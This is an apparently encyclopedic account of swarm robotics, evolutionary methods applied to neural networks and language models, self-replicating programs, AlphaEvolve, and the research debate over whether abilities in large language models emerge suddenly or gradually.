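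Every robot carried the same program and a picture of the desired shape. A person placed four seed robots beside the packed crowd to mark where the shape should begin. The seeds sent out the number 0, their neighbours passed on 1, the next robots 2, and so on, which gave each robot a rough count of its steps from the seeds. Robots on the outer edge used their neighbours' numbers to detect that they were free to move. To avoid jams, they set off at random, a few at a time, and followed the edge of the crowd until they reached the seeds.

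Each robot worked out its position from its distances to robots whose positions were already known. One distance meant that it was somewhere on a circle around the other robot. A second usually narrowed this to two points, and a third, from a robot not in line with the first two, showed which point was correct. Once a robot knew its own position, others could use it as a reference. A moving robot kept following the edge of the group until it was inside the shape. It stopped when it was about to leave the shape again or had reached a stationary robot with the same step number, so the shape grew in layers.

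The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours, without human intervention. The shapes were recognisable but slightly warped, because small errors in position passed from one robot to the next. Slow robots caused traffic jams. Moving robots also knocked into the waiting crowd and left sharp corners, which caused further collisions. The mathematical models had predicted none of these problems, and *Autonomous robots* (2014) quotes Nagpal's conclusion that "a simulation can only go so far".

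Rare faults become common in a large swarm. If each robot had a one in a thousand chance of failing in any hour, a 12-hour run with 1,024 robots would have about 12 failures. A stuck robot cannot easily detect that it is stuck, but its neighbours can detect that its distance from them is not changing. The researchers used such checks so that robots could restart their motors or signal others to go around. These checks were probably their most useful contribution, since one blocked robot could otherwise have stopped the whole process.

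The thousand robots had no common clock and spent much of the time waiting for one another, so the roboticist Hod Lipson missed how the swarm worked when he admired them for performing "in sort of perfect synchrony", as The Scientist's *Collective Robot Behavior* reports. Popular Science's *1,024 Robots Self-Assemble Into Any Shape You Want* called the swarm "kinda creepy" until one realised how slow it was. A more serious limit was that the Kilobots moved and measured locally but followed a plan supplied by a person. Fire ants that reach water can form a suitable structure without being shown one, and Rubenstein said in National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots* that nobody really understood how to make robots do this.

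### Working backwards from the group

In principle, one can easily predict what a rule will do by running it. Designing a swarm requires working backwards from the desired group behaviour to a rule for the individual that produces it. There is no general method for this, and a small change to the rule can change the group's behaviour completely.

Researchers have found a method for some families of tasks. Rubenstein and his colleagues proved that their program would form any solid shape without holes, within certain limits, so a user who wants a new shape needs to supply only a picture of it. The proof assumes that robots move and measure as the model specifies, and it does not cover other tasks, such as searching a building. Evolutionary algorithms are more flexible. In 2018 Gábor Vásárhelyi, Tamás Vicsek and their colleagues in Budapest wrote flocking rules for drones with 11 adjustable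 numbers, used an evolutionary algorithm to set them, and flew 30 drones outdoors without a central controller. But evolved rules are not guaranteed to work outside the conditions in which they were trained. For example, some of the s-bots' evolved transport controllers were very sensitive to the size of the object.

In 2020 Melanie Schranz and colleagues surveyed swarm robots in research and industry and found that real applications were still rare. Many industrial projects used several robots but controlled them centrally. They gave three main reasons. Companies find it hard to prove that behaviour arising from local interactions will be acceptable, existing communication networks tend to run through a central point, and testing a swarm in a working factory is risky while simulations may be inaccurate.

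Cost is another obstacle. A cheap robot like the Kilobot can do very little, and a robot that can do useful work is expensive to buy by the thousand. A swarm also has to compete with a single computer directing ordinary robots, which is usually hard to beat where radio coverage is reliable and the floor plan is known.

### Drones, warehouses and light shows

The American military's research agency, DARPA, tried a mixture of local and central control in its OFFSET programme, which began in 2017. The goal was for small infantry units to direct up to 250 drones and ground robots in a city. Teams held a series of field trials, ending at Fort Campbell in late 2021. In one team's system, a single commander wearing a virtual-reality headset chose tactics such as surrounding a building, and software assigned vehicles to carry them out. Each vehicle handled much of its own navigation.

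Raytheon's team reported that one person had controlled 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. Julie Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload during the final trial and estimated that it passed the overload threshold about 3% of the time. These results are good evidence that one person can supervise more than a hundred machines, but weaker evidence for swarm intelligence, because the commander and the assignment software made the group's main decisions.

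Mastej (2025), in *Swarm Intelligence*, defines a swarm strictly as a decentralised group whose members have no access to global knowledge. By this definition, the largest groups of robots are not swarms. In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, along with DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' routes. Drone light shows are an even clearer example. In October 2025 a single computer controlled almost 16,000 drones flying over the Chinese city of Liuyang. The drones looked far more like a flock than the Kilobots did, but people had planned their paths in advance, the method Reynolds had wanted to avoid.

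Systems that come closer to the definition are much smaller. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from Swarmer in combat more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. Soldiers chose the target, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another. Vicsek's group has flown about 100 drones that coordinate right of way with one another in shared airspace, but only in a trial.

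Decentralised control has an advantage in war that it lacks in a warehouse, because an enemy can jam the link to a central computer. But military buyers also want someone in charge. In early 2026 the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", its name for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for groups of drones.

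## Evolution and cellular automata joined to neural networks, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used evolution strategies, an old type of evolutionary algorithm, to train neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots. The usual method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards. It normally adjusts a network's weights (the strengths of its connections) by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the result. Evolution strategies adjust the weights using only a score for the whole network's performance.

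### The 2017 update

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, started with one network and made many copies, adding different random noise to the weights of each. Every copy played a whole game and received a score. The program then updated the original network:

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + α × [1 / (n × σ)] × Σ F(i) × ε(i)

- θ(t) is the list of weights in generation t, and n is the number of copies.
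- ε(i) is the noise for copy i, and σ sets its size, so copy i has the weights θ(t) + σ × ε(i).
- F(i) is the score of copy i, and α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, σ is 0.1, and two copies have noise of +1 and −1. Their weights are 2.1 and 1.9. If they score 5.2 and 4.8, multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives 0.4. Dividing that by n × σ, which is 0.2, gives 2. This result is the slope of the score between the two copies, so the method estimates by trial what backpropagation would calculate. With α at 0.01, the new weight is 2.02. The copies don't survive into the next generation or exchange parts, so the method only loosely resembles natural selection.

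Evolution strategies had a practical advantage in that the work was easy to divide among many computers. Each computer could recreate the others' noise from a shared random seed, so they only had to exchange scores. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari games, an hour of training with evolution strategies took about as much computation as a day with an established reinforcement learning method. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28, and generally needed three to ten times as much game experience. Salimans and his co-authors called them a viable alternative, and these results support that claim.

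### Evolving language models

The networks in this line of work had at most a few million weights. Language models have billions, and many researchers assumed that random noise in so many dimensions would almost never point in a useful direction. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained language models on a puzzle called Countdown and found that 30 noisy copies per generation were enough. Given the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 and the target 950, for example, a model should answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

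Evolution strategies raised the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement learning result was 32.5%, from GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models tested.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same evolutionary code with a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Two models appear in both studies. Between the first study and the second, the smaller Llama model's score on Countdown went from 16.8% to 15.2% with evolution strategies and from 14.5% to 37.6% with GRPO. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights went from 37.3% to 53.0% with evolution strategies and from 14.8%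 to 56.4% with GRPO. The studies may have differed in other settings, but much of the original advantage seems to have come from a weak GRPO baseline.

Abdi and colleagues also found that after the Qwen model had stopped improving at Countdown, its performance on an older test of common sense kept falling with further evolution, to about 10% below its best level. GRPO caused no such decline. Evolution also moved the weights about a thousand times further from their starting values than GRPO did, probably because the noise alters every weight, whether or not it matters for the task. This part of the study covered only one model and one older skill.

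*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that made much larger populations practical. Ordinary noise needs a random number for each weight, or about 17 million for a square matrix with 4,096 rows. EGGROLL multiplies a random column by a random row, so it needs only 8,192. Fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights this way raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 7% to 33%.

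They also trained a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer (the usual design for language models) of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58. But training it took around 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer used a plain form of gradient descent that developers seldom choose for such models.

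In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (September 2026), Kaya and Hashemi analyzed the shortcut mathematically. They constructed a case in which it drives the weights away from the best solution, but showed that for a matrix of width 4,096 it adds only about 0.1% to the variance of each estimate. Their faster version scores each noise pattern once instead of also scoring its mirror image. Given the same running time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings and never significantly worse. Evolution strategies are therefore a practical way to fine-tune models of at least up to 14 billion weights, especially when memory is limited, but the case for using them to train a language model from scratch is much weaker.

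Even in fine-tuning, evolution may contribute little to the improvement. Yulu Gan, who helped lead the 2025 Countdown study, later tested a method without it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made a single generation of up to 5,000 random variations of a trained model, kept the 50 that did best on some practice questions, and let those 50 vote on the answer to each new question. With equal computation for training, this mostly matched or beat both evolution strategies and reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement came from better formatting. The comparison with reinforcement learning also favored the new method, because the reinforcement learning models answered each question only once, but the evolved models had 50 votes too.

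Random guessing works here because large, well-trained models have many useful variants close by. Gan and Isola found very few in small models, and an untrained network has almost none. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a related explanation for why small populations succeed, that only a few of the billions of directions matter much for fine-tuning. Guessing has limits, though. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 variations and found improved versions for school mathematics problems in 12 of 18 models, but none in any model for three other behaviours.

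### Cellular automata with trained rules

Swarm designers have no general way to work backwards from a desired group behaviour to a rule for each member, but neural cellular automata provide a way to do this for patterns on a grid. In 2020, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule of a cellular automaton with a small neural network, the same for every cell. Each cell held 16 numbers, some of which set its colour. At every step, the network used the numbers in a cell and its neighbours to calculate how the cell should change.

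The researchers started with a single living cell, ran the automaton for several dozen steps and compared the result with a picture, such as one of a lizard. They then used backpropagation through all those steps to adjust the network. After many repetitions, the cell grew into the lizard, and when training included damaged lizards, the automaton learned to regrow missing parts. No cell stored the picture or its own position. But people chose the picture, and training compared the whole grid with it, which no cell could do.

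Untrained rules have also been useful for training language models. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could benefit from training on cellular automata before training on any text. They ran automata on a 12 by 12 grid, with ten possible states for each cell, and used a network with random weights to give each run a new rule. They discarded runs that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size, because those were too predictable. The language model received each run as a sequence of small patches and had to predict the next patch. Because every run had a different rule, the model had to infer the rule from the earlier steps.

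After training on 164 million patches and markers of this kind, the model moved on to ordinary text. Lee and colleagues compared it with models that had no preliminary training, and with others that had first seen nested brackets, general web text or educational web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. Compared with no preliminary training, training on automata first lowered perplexity by about 4% to 6% in most tests and let models reach the same level 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. A 6% reduction would lower a perplexity of 20 to 18.8. Automata also worked better than the other kinds of preliminary training, even when the educational text was about ten times as long.

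Effects on reasoning tests were uneven. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, models improved only from 36.6% solved to 37.9%. On a mixed set of tasks with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, while a programming test showed no significant gain. The largest model had 3 billion weights, so the benefit may not carry over to much bigger ones.

Most of the benefit came through the attention layers, which let a model relate a piece of text to earlier pieces. This makes sense if the automata mainly give practice in finding and applying a rule. Models of code gained most from simpler automata, and models of web text and mathematics from more complex ones, so no single level of complexity, such as the edge of chaos, was best for all of them. The automata provided easily generated exercises for a network that then learned language from human writing, but they did not become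 intelligent themselves.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra began with a program that its designer had written to copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead began with a "primordial soup" of 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. Most used BFF, a language with ten instructions that move two pointers, add 1 to a byte or subtract 1 from it, copy a byte between the pointers' locations, or form a loop. The other 246 possible byte values do nothing when executed.

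In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and split it back into two. Since a program could overwrite itself or its partner, one that happened to copy itself over its partner would multiply. There was no fitness function. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether the first copiers had appeared by chance in the initial random code. Copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When the researchers added a single hand-written copier at the start, it took over in 22% of runs of that length. Takeovers therefore rarely came from copiers already in the random code. They were also about as common without mutation as with it. The researchers concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. In a language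 with a single instruction, where their shortest hand-written copier was 60 bytes long, no copiers appeared even after billions of executions.

These controls measured takeovers, so they could not distinguish a copier's first appearance from its spread. In July 2026, a Google team that included two of the original researchers corrected the conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test that could recognise a single copier and counted how many programs each method had to examine to find one.

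| Method | Average number of programs examined |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 also made common | 94,000 |

The soup was about six times as efficient as plain random sampling, but only about one-fiftieth as efficient as the best-tuned sampling. The tuning used knowledge of the problem. For example, the value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one program apart. Still, anyone can generate bytes in these proportions without simulating an ecosystem. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find copiers, though copiers need it to spread. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search.

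In another Google study from the same month, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying could evolve together with a useful skill. They used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine language of the Z80, an old microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 regions and gave each region a polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three random inputs had a 100% chance of running with its chosen partner, minus a small penalty for slow calculation. Other programs had a 30% chance. Programs that answered correctly still had to copy themselves.

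Early copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, leaving no room for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as these copiers spread. Later copiers used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This took only a few bytes, so the rest of the program could evolve to solve the task. When the researchers disabled that instruction, programs slowly evolved a copying loop from a simpler one. Pressure to solve tasks sped up both changes.

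The tasks were small, with inputs from 0 to 15, and the program had to produce only the remainder after dividing the answer by 256. A typical hard case was n³ + n² + n + 3. A table of all sixteen answers would fit in 16 bytes, half the length of a program. Even so, populations that worked on one polynomial alone solved at most 15 of the 32, although each had 32 times as many programs as a region in the main experiment. Giving partial credit for numerically close answers did not help, presumably because a program with a nearly correct answer need not be close to a correct program. Letting 5% of pairings cross between regions did help, because solutions to easy polynomials could then become starting points for harder ones, much as simple functions had in Avida.

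Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the computer copied the programs. This version solved more of the hard tasks, since programs could use all their bytes for calculation. Evolved copying is therefore a handicap when the only goal is to solve the polynomial, but it produced a greater variety of routes to each solution, which may interest people who study the origin of life.

### AlphaEvolve

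Genetic programming changes code blindly, and most of its changes make a program worse. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has a language model propose the changes. A person first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any new version and returns a score. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
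2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, and a language model writes changes to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. If the program is good, or usefully different from the others, the archive keeps it for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It arranged 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that all touch a central one; the previous record was 592. Google also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres.

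A computer can check whether 593 spheres fit, so the mathematical results do not depend on anyone's opinion of the method. DeepMind tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time on two problems, finding matrix multiplication algorithms and packing spheres. Results got worse when the model always started from the original program, when the prompt left out helpful context, and when only a small language model wrote the changes. This suggests that both evolution and the model contributed.

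Outsiders cannot repeat those tests because Google has not released the code. *TurboEvolve* (2026), which presents a newer system, therefore lists AlphaEvolve's published scores only for reference and reruns open competitors at matched cost. Open systems have caught up with AlphaEvolve on some problems. One is to fit 32 circles inside a square without overlap so that their radii have the largest possible sum. *CodeEvolve* (2025) beat AlphaEvolve's published total of 2.93794 with language models from several companies and no special tuning. Even a small open model reached 2.93957 after extra rounds, so on this problem, at least, the result did not depend on one particular model.

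### Repeated sampling as a rival

A simpler way to use the same ingredients is to ask a language model for many programs independently and keep the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and compared it with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each method had $20 per problem, models from the same family and the same minimal hints. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second baseline, which showed the model a random handful of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of score, matched or beat it on six. Neither baseline favoured better programs as parents, so neither used Darwinian selection until the final choice of a winner.

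The second baseline also equalled or passed AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, probably for far less money. But on the eleven-dimensional spheres both baselines reached only 438, well short of AlphaEvolve's 593. ShinkaEvolve, which also uses evolutionary search, reached only 402, so the gap may reflect AlphaEvolve's larger budget and expert hints as much as its search method. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so small differences mean little. They also mention a later study by George Tsoukalas and others, in which each experiment cost hundreds of dollars and a very simple system was again competitive with AlphaEvolve, this time at proving open theorems.

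How people set up a problem made a bigger difference. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the tested methods improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement nearly twenty times as large as the first. In another test, ShinkaEvolve found a known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

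The evaluator can also limit what any search achieves. In another experiment, the systems designed procedures that answered competition mathematics questions by combining several calls to a language model. Each search tested its candidates on so few questions that the winner was often lucky, and accuracy dropped by more than 10% on new questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer did better than any of the designs. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates on more questions, without changing the search, independent sampling found a procedure about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

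Evolutionary search is still useful. Building on earlier programs should help when a solution needs many steps and each step visibly raises the score, and DeepMind's own tests suggest that it sometimes does. But selection works on whatever the language model proposes, and the model can propose sensible changes because it has learned from an enormous amount of human code. That knowledge, which Koza's programs lacked, is probably the main reason AlphaEvolve can improve long programs that random swaps would break.

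The early enthusiasts hoped that intelligence would arise from simple parts without a designer. The digital soups come closest to testing that hope, and they produced copying, along with some arithmetic when people set the tasks. AlphaEvolve and the evolved language models support a different hope, that variation and selection can improve an already capable system if someone can write a reliable test. A believer could answer that a language model is a huge collection of simple units, and that nobody programmed its abilities one by one. That is a better argument for the old hope than anything evolution has added to these models, though the models learned from text that people wrote.

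## Sudden abilities in language models, 2022 to 2026

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text, yet it also picks up arithmetic, translation and programming. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend among smaller models would not have predicted it. Weak emergence is a different idea, since it depends on whether there is a quicker way to find out what a system will do than running it, not on the system's size.

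Arithmetic was one of their main examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation increased by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

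A second example of mistaken doubt involves the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single worked example, and its developers suspected that the design was at fault. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and much the same design as GPT-3, later beat chance without that change. Size alone did not determine performance on 14 other tests, where a PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance while two models more than twice as large did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

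### Scoring a ten-step answer

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring had created the jumps. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns a point only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
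|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

When the average number of correct steps on a ten-step problem rises modestly, from 8 to 9.9, the share of fully correct answers rises more than eightfold. A weaker model that gets each step right half the time would answer about one problem in a thousand correctly, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability altogether.

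Schaeffer and his co-authors put this into a formula for a model with N weights and an answer of L tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text:

Accuracy(N) ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The term (N/c)^α is the model's loss per token, a measure of prediction error that falls smoothly as N grows. The exponential of minus the loss is the probability of getting one token right. Raising that probability to the power L turns the smooth improvement into a steep curve when the answer is long.

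"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability came from how answers were scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but rescoring the same outputs by the number of wrong digits showed gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The paper also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh score. That may be its most persuasive result, because nobody had reported such jumps in vision.

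Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". This claim goes too far, although the choice of metric clearly explains some of the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains, and had found such gains on six BIG-Bench tasks. But they also pointed out that the scoring does not explain why the intermediate steps improve when they do. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the 2023 paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

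Usefulness can also have a real threshold. A company that wants a ten-step payroll calculation gains little from nine correct steps if it doesn't know which step is wrong. When step accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the number of faulty results per hundred falls from 65 to 10, and the job may suddenly be worth handing over to the model. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about policy, where the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. Smooth progress on each step does little to reassure someone worried about what a model can do once all the steps work.

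### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps that gentler scoring did not remove in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same training loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. A loss of 2.2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

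Du and colleagues rescored the two exam tests with continuous measures, and the threshold remained. One of those measures began to improve earlier, but they argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. The 2.2 figure applies only to their mixture of text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

Chance also affects when a jump appears. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. The split persisted under a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share of successful ones rose gradually.

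Variation between training runs can make a gradual change look abrupt. If 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has about a 30% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, and could easily conclude that the ability needs the larger size. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size because of the cost. Zhao's group approximated repeated runs of real language models by resetting the last layer of a trained model 80 times, and again found two clusters in the smaller model. This is weaker evidence than training each model from the beginning, but it suggests that both sides of the dispute had concluded too much from single runs.

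In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Pythia, a family of open models saved at many points during training. They used ten versions of each of five sizes, trained from different random seeds. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence by recalling what had followed the same symbol earlier. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models usually learned it earlier in training.

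The ability appeared when certain attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens the model uses, began attending to the right tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took a model saved just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns they would have just after it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could. This is good evidence that the jump reflected a change in the model, though the largest model tested had only 410 million weights.

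The researchers also trained transformers to predict cellular automata. Each new cell depended on only three cells in the previous row, but as rows grew longer, those cells became harder to find and learning changed from gradual to abrupt. With 512 cells, a model failed to learn unless they guided its attention towards the right neighbours, in which case it learned immediately.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

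If a jump in ability has a cause inside the model, it may be possible to predict it. Snell and colleagues gave weak models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a higher loss, meaning in less capable models. Using more examples shifted it further. By extending this trend back to almost no examples, they could estimate when ordinary models would acquire the ability. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the weak ones. That is useful but short notice, since the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3 took about thirteen times as much computation to train as the 13-billion-weight version.

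In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when an ability would appear within a single training run. He trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds, and watched for an attention head that attends to the preceding token, a known precursor of the ability to continue repeated sequences. The ability appeared a median of 975 training steps after the precursor, or about 15% of the ability's total time to appear. A fall in the training loss typically gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed his prediction rule before applying it to new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with one new setup and in nine of ten with another.

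He also tried to break the rule. He designed an artificial language in which looking at the preceding token was useful for another reason, and prevented the models from learning the repetition task. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter rule that combined two signs gave none. This is a much better test than most claims about emergence have been given, but the method works only if the precursor is already known, and people generally don't know the precursors of the abilities that matter most in large models.

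Specific abilities of large models have been harder to predict than training loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) asked why. In 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* still described forecasts of task performance from scale as noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used transcripts from tests that models had largely mastered to predict how models would perform six months later. Its predictions underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025.

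OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, nevertheless wants developers to track progress by loss, and released the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures cannot be compared with Du's 2.2 because OpenAI measured loss on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

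Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. He gives a specific range but doesn't name the abilities, which makes the prediction harder to check. Loss in this sense also excludes gains from later training, which can be large.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

Melanie Mitchell, who had re-examined Packard's cellular automata in 1993, joined David and John Krakauer in objecting to the use of "emergence" for any sudden or surprising gain. In physics, the word implies that a simpler description of the whole has become possible. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and volume to predict its flow without tracking individual molecules. Mitchell and the Krakauers argue that to show emergence in a language model, researchers must find a comparable simplification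 inside the network and show that the ability depends on it.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple, nearly identical parts produce order, as in water and crystals. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each of its weights individually to fit an enormous amount of human writing. The more knowledge that writing contains, the less surprising it is that the model acquires it. This distinction seems right, and it weakens the comparison with the Game of Life, whose rule contains no information about gliders or anything else in the world. The attention patterns that Baherwani's group later found provide some of the evidence Krakauer and colleagues wanted, at least for a few simple abilities.

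Krakauer and his co-authors make a less convincing claim about intelligence, which they define as doing more with less by finding compact ideas that carry over from one problem to another. They compare language models to calculators, which are very capable but not intelligent, and see little reason to expect intelligence from training aimed at benchmarks. But a calculator only carries out procedures that someone built into it, whereas language models have since proved theorems that no person had been able to prove. One can still decline to call the models intelligent because they use so much energy and data, but that definition doesn't help predict what they will be able to do next.

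### Neural networks and the failure of pessimism

The history of neural networks complicates the expectation that today's AI will repeat the old disappointments. In July 1958, after a demonstration of Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. This was hype, since the computer in the demonstration had only learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

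The reaction was at least as mistaken. Minsky and Papert's 1969 proofs, which are still correct, concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. But they also suspected that adding layers would lead nowhere, and much of the field lost interest. A critic in 1975 could have listed the perceptron among the great failures of AI. In the 1980s backpropagation provided a practical way to train several layers, and with far more data and computing power, the same basic approach later produced every major language model.

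Others underestimated what such networks could learn without explicit programming. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls thinking in 1983 that people would have to deliberately build the link between words and meanings into a machine. He quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton said that a successful system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

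One recovery does not show that every abandoned idea will recover. Hugo de Garis also thought that larger networks would solve his problems, and he never produced a working brain. But by the late 2010s at least, researchers could measure steady improvement in neural networks as they added data and computing power, which his project lacked. Nobody could have told the two cases apart just by knowing that there had been earlier hype.

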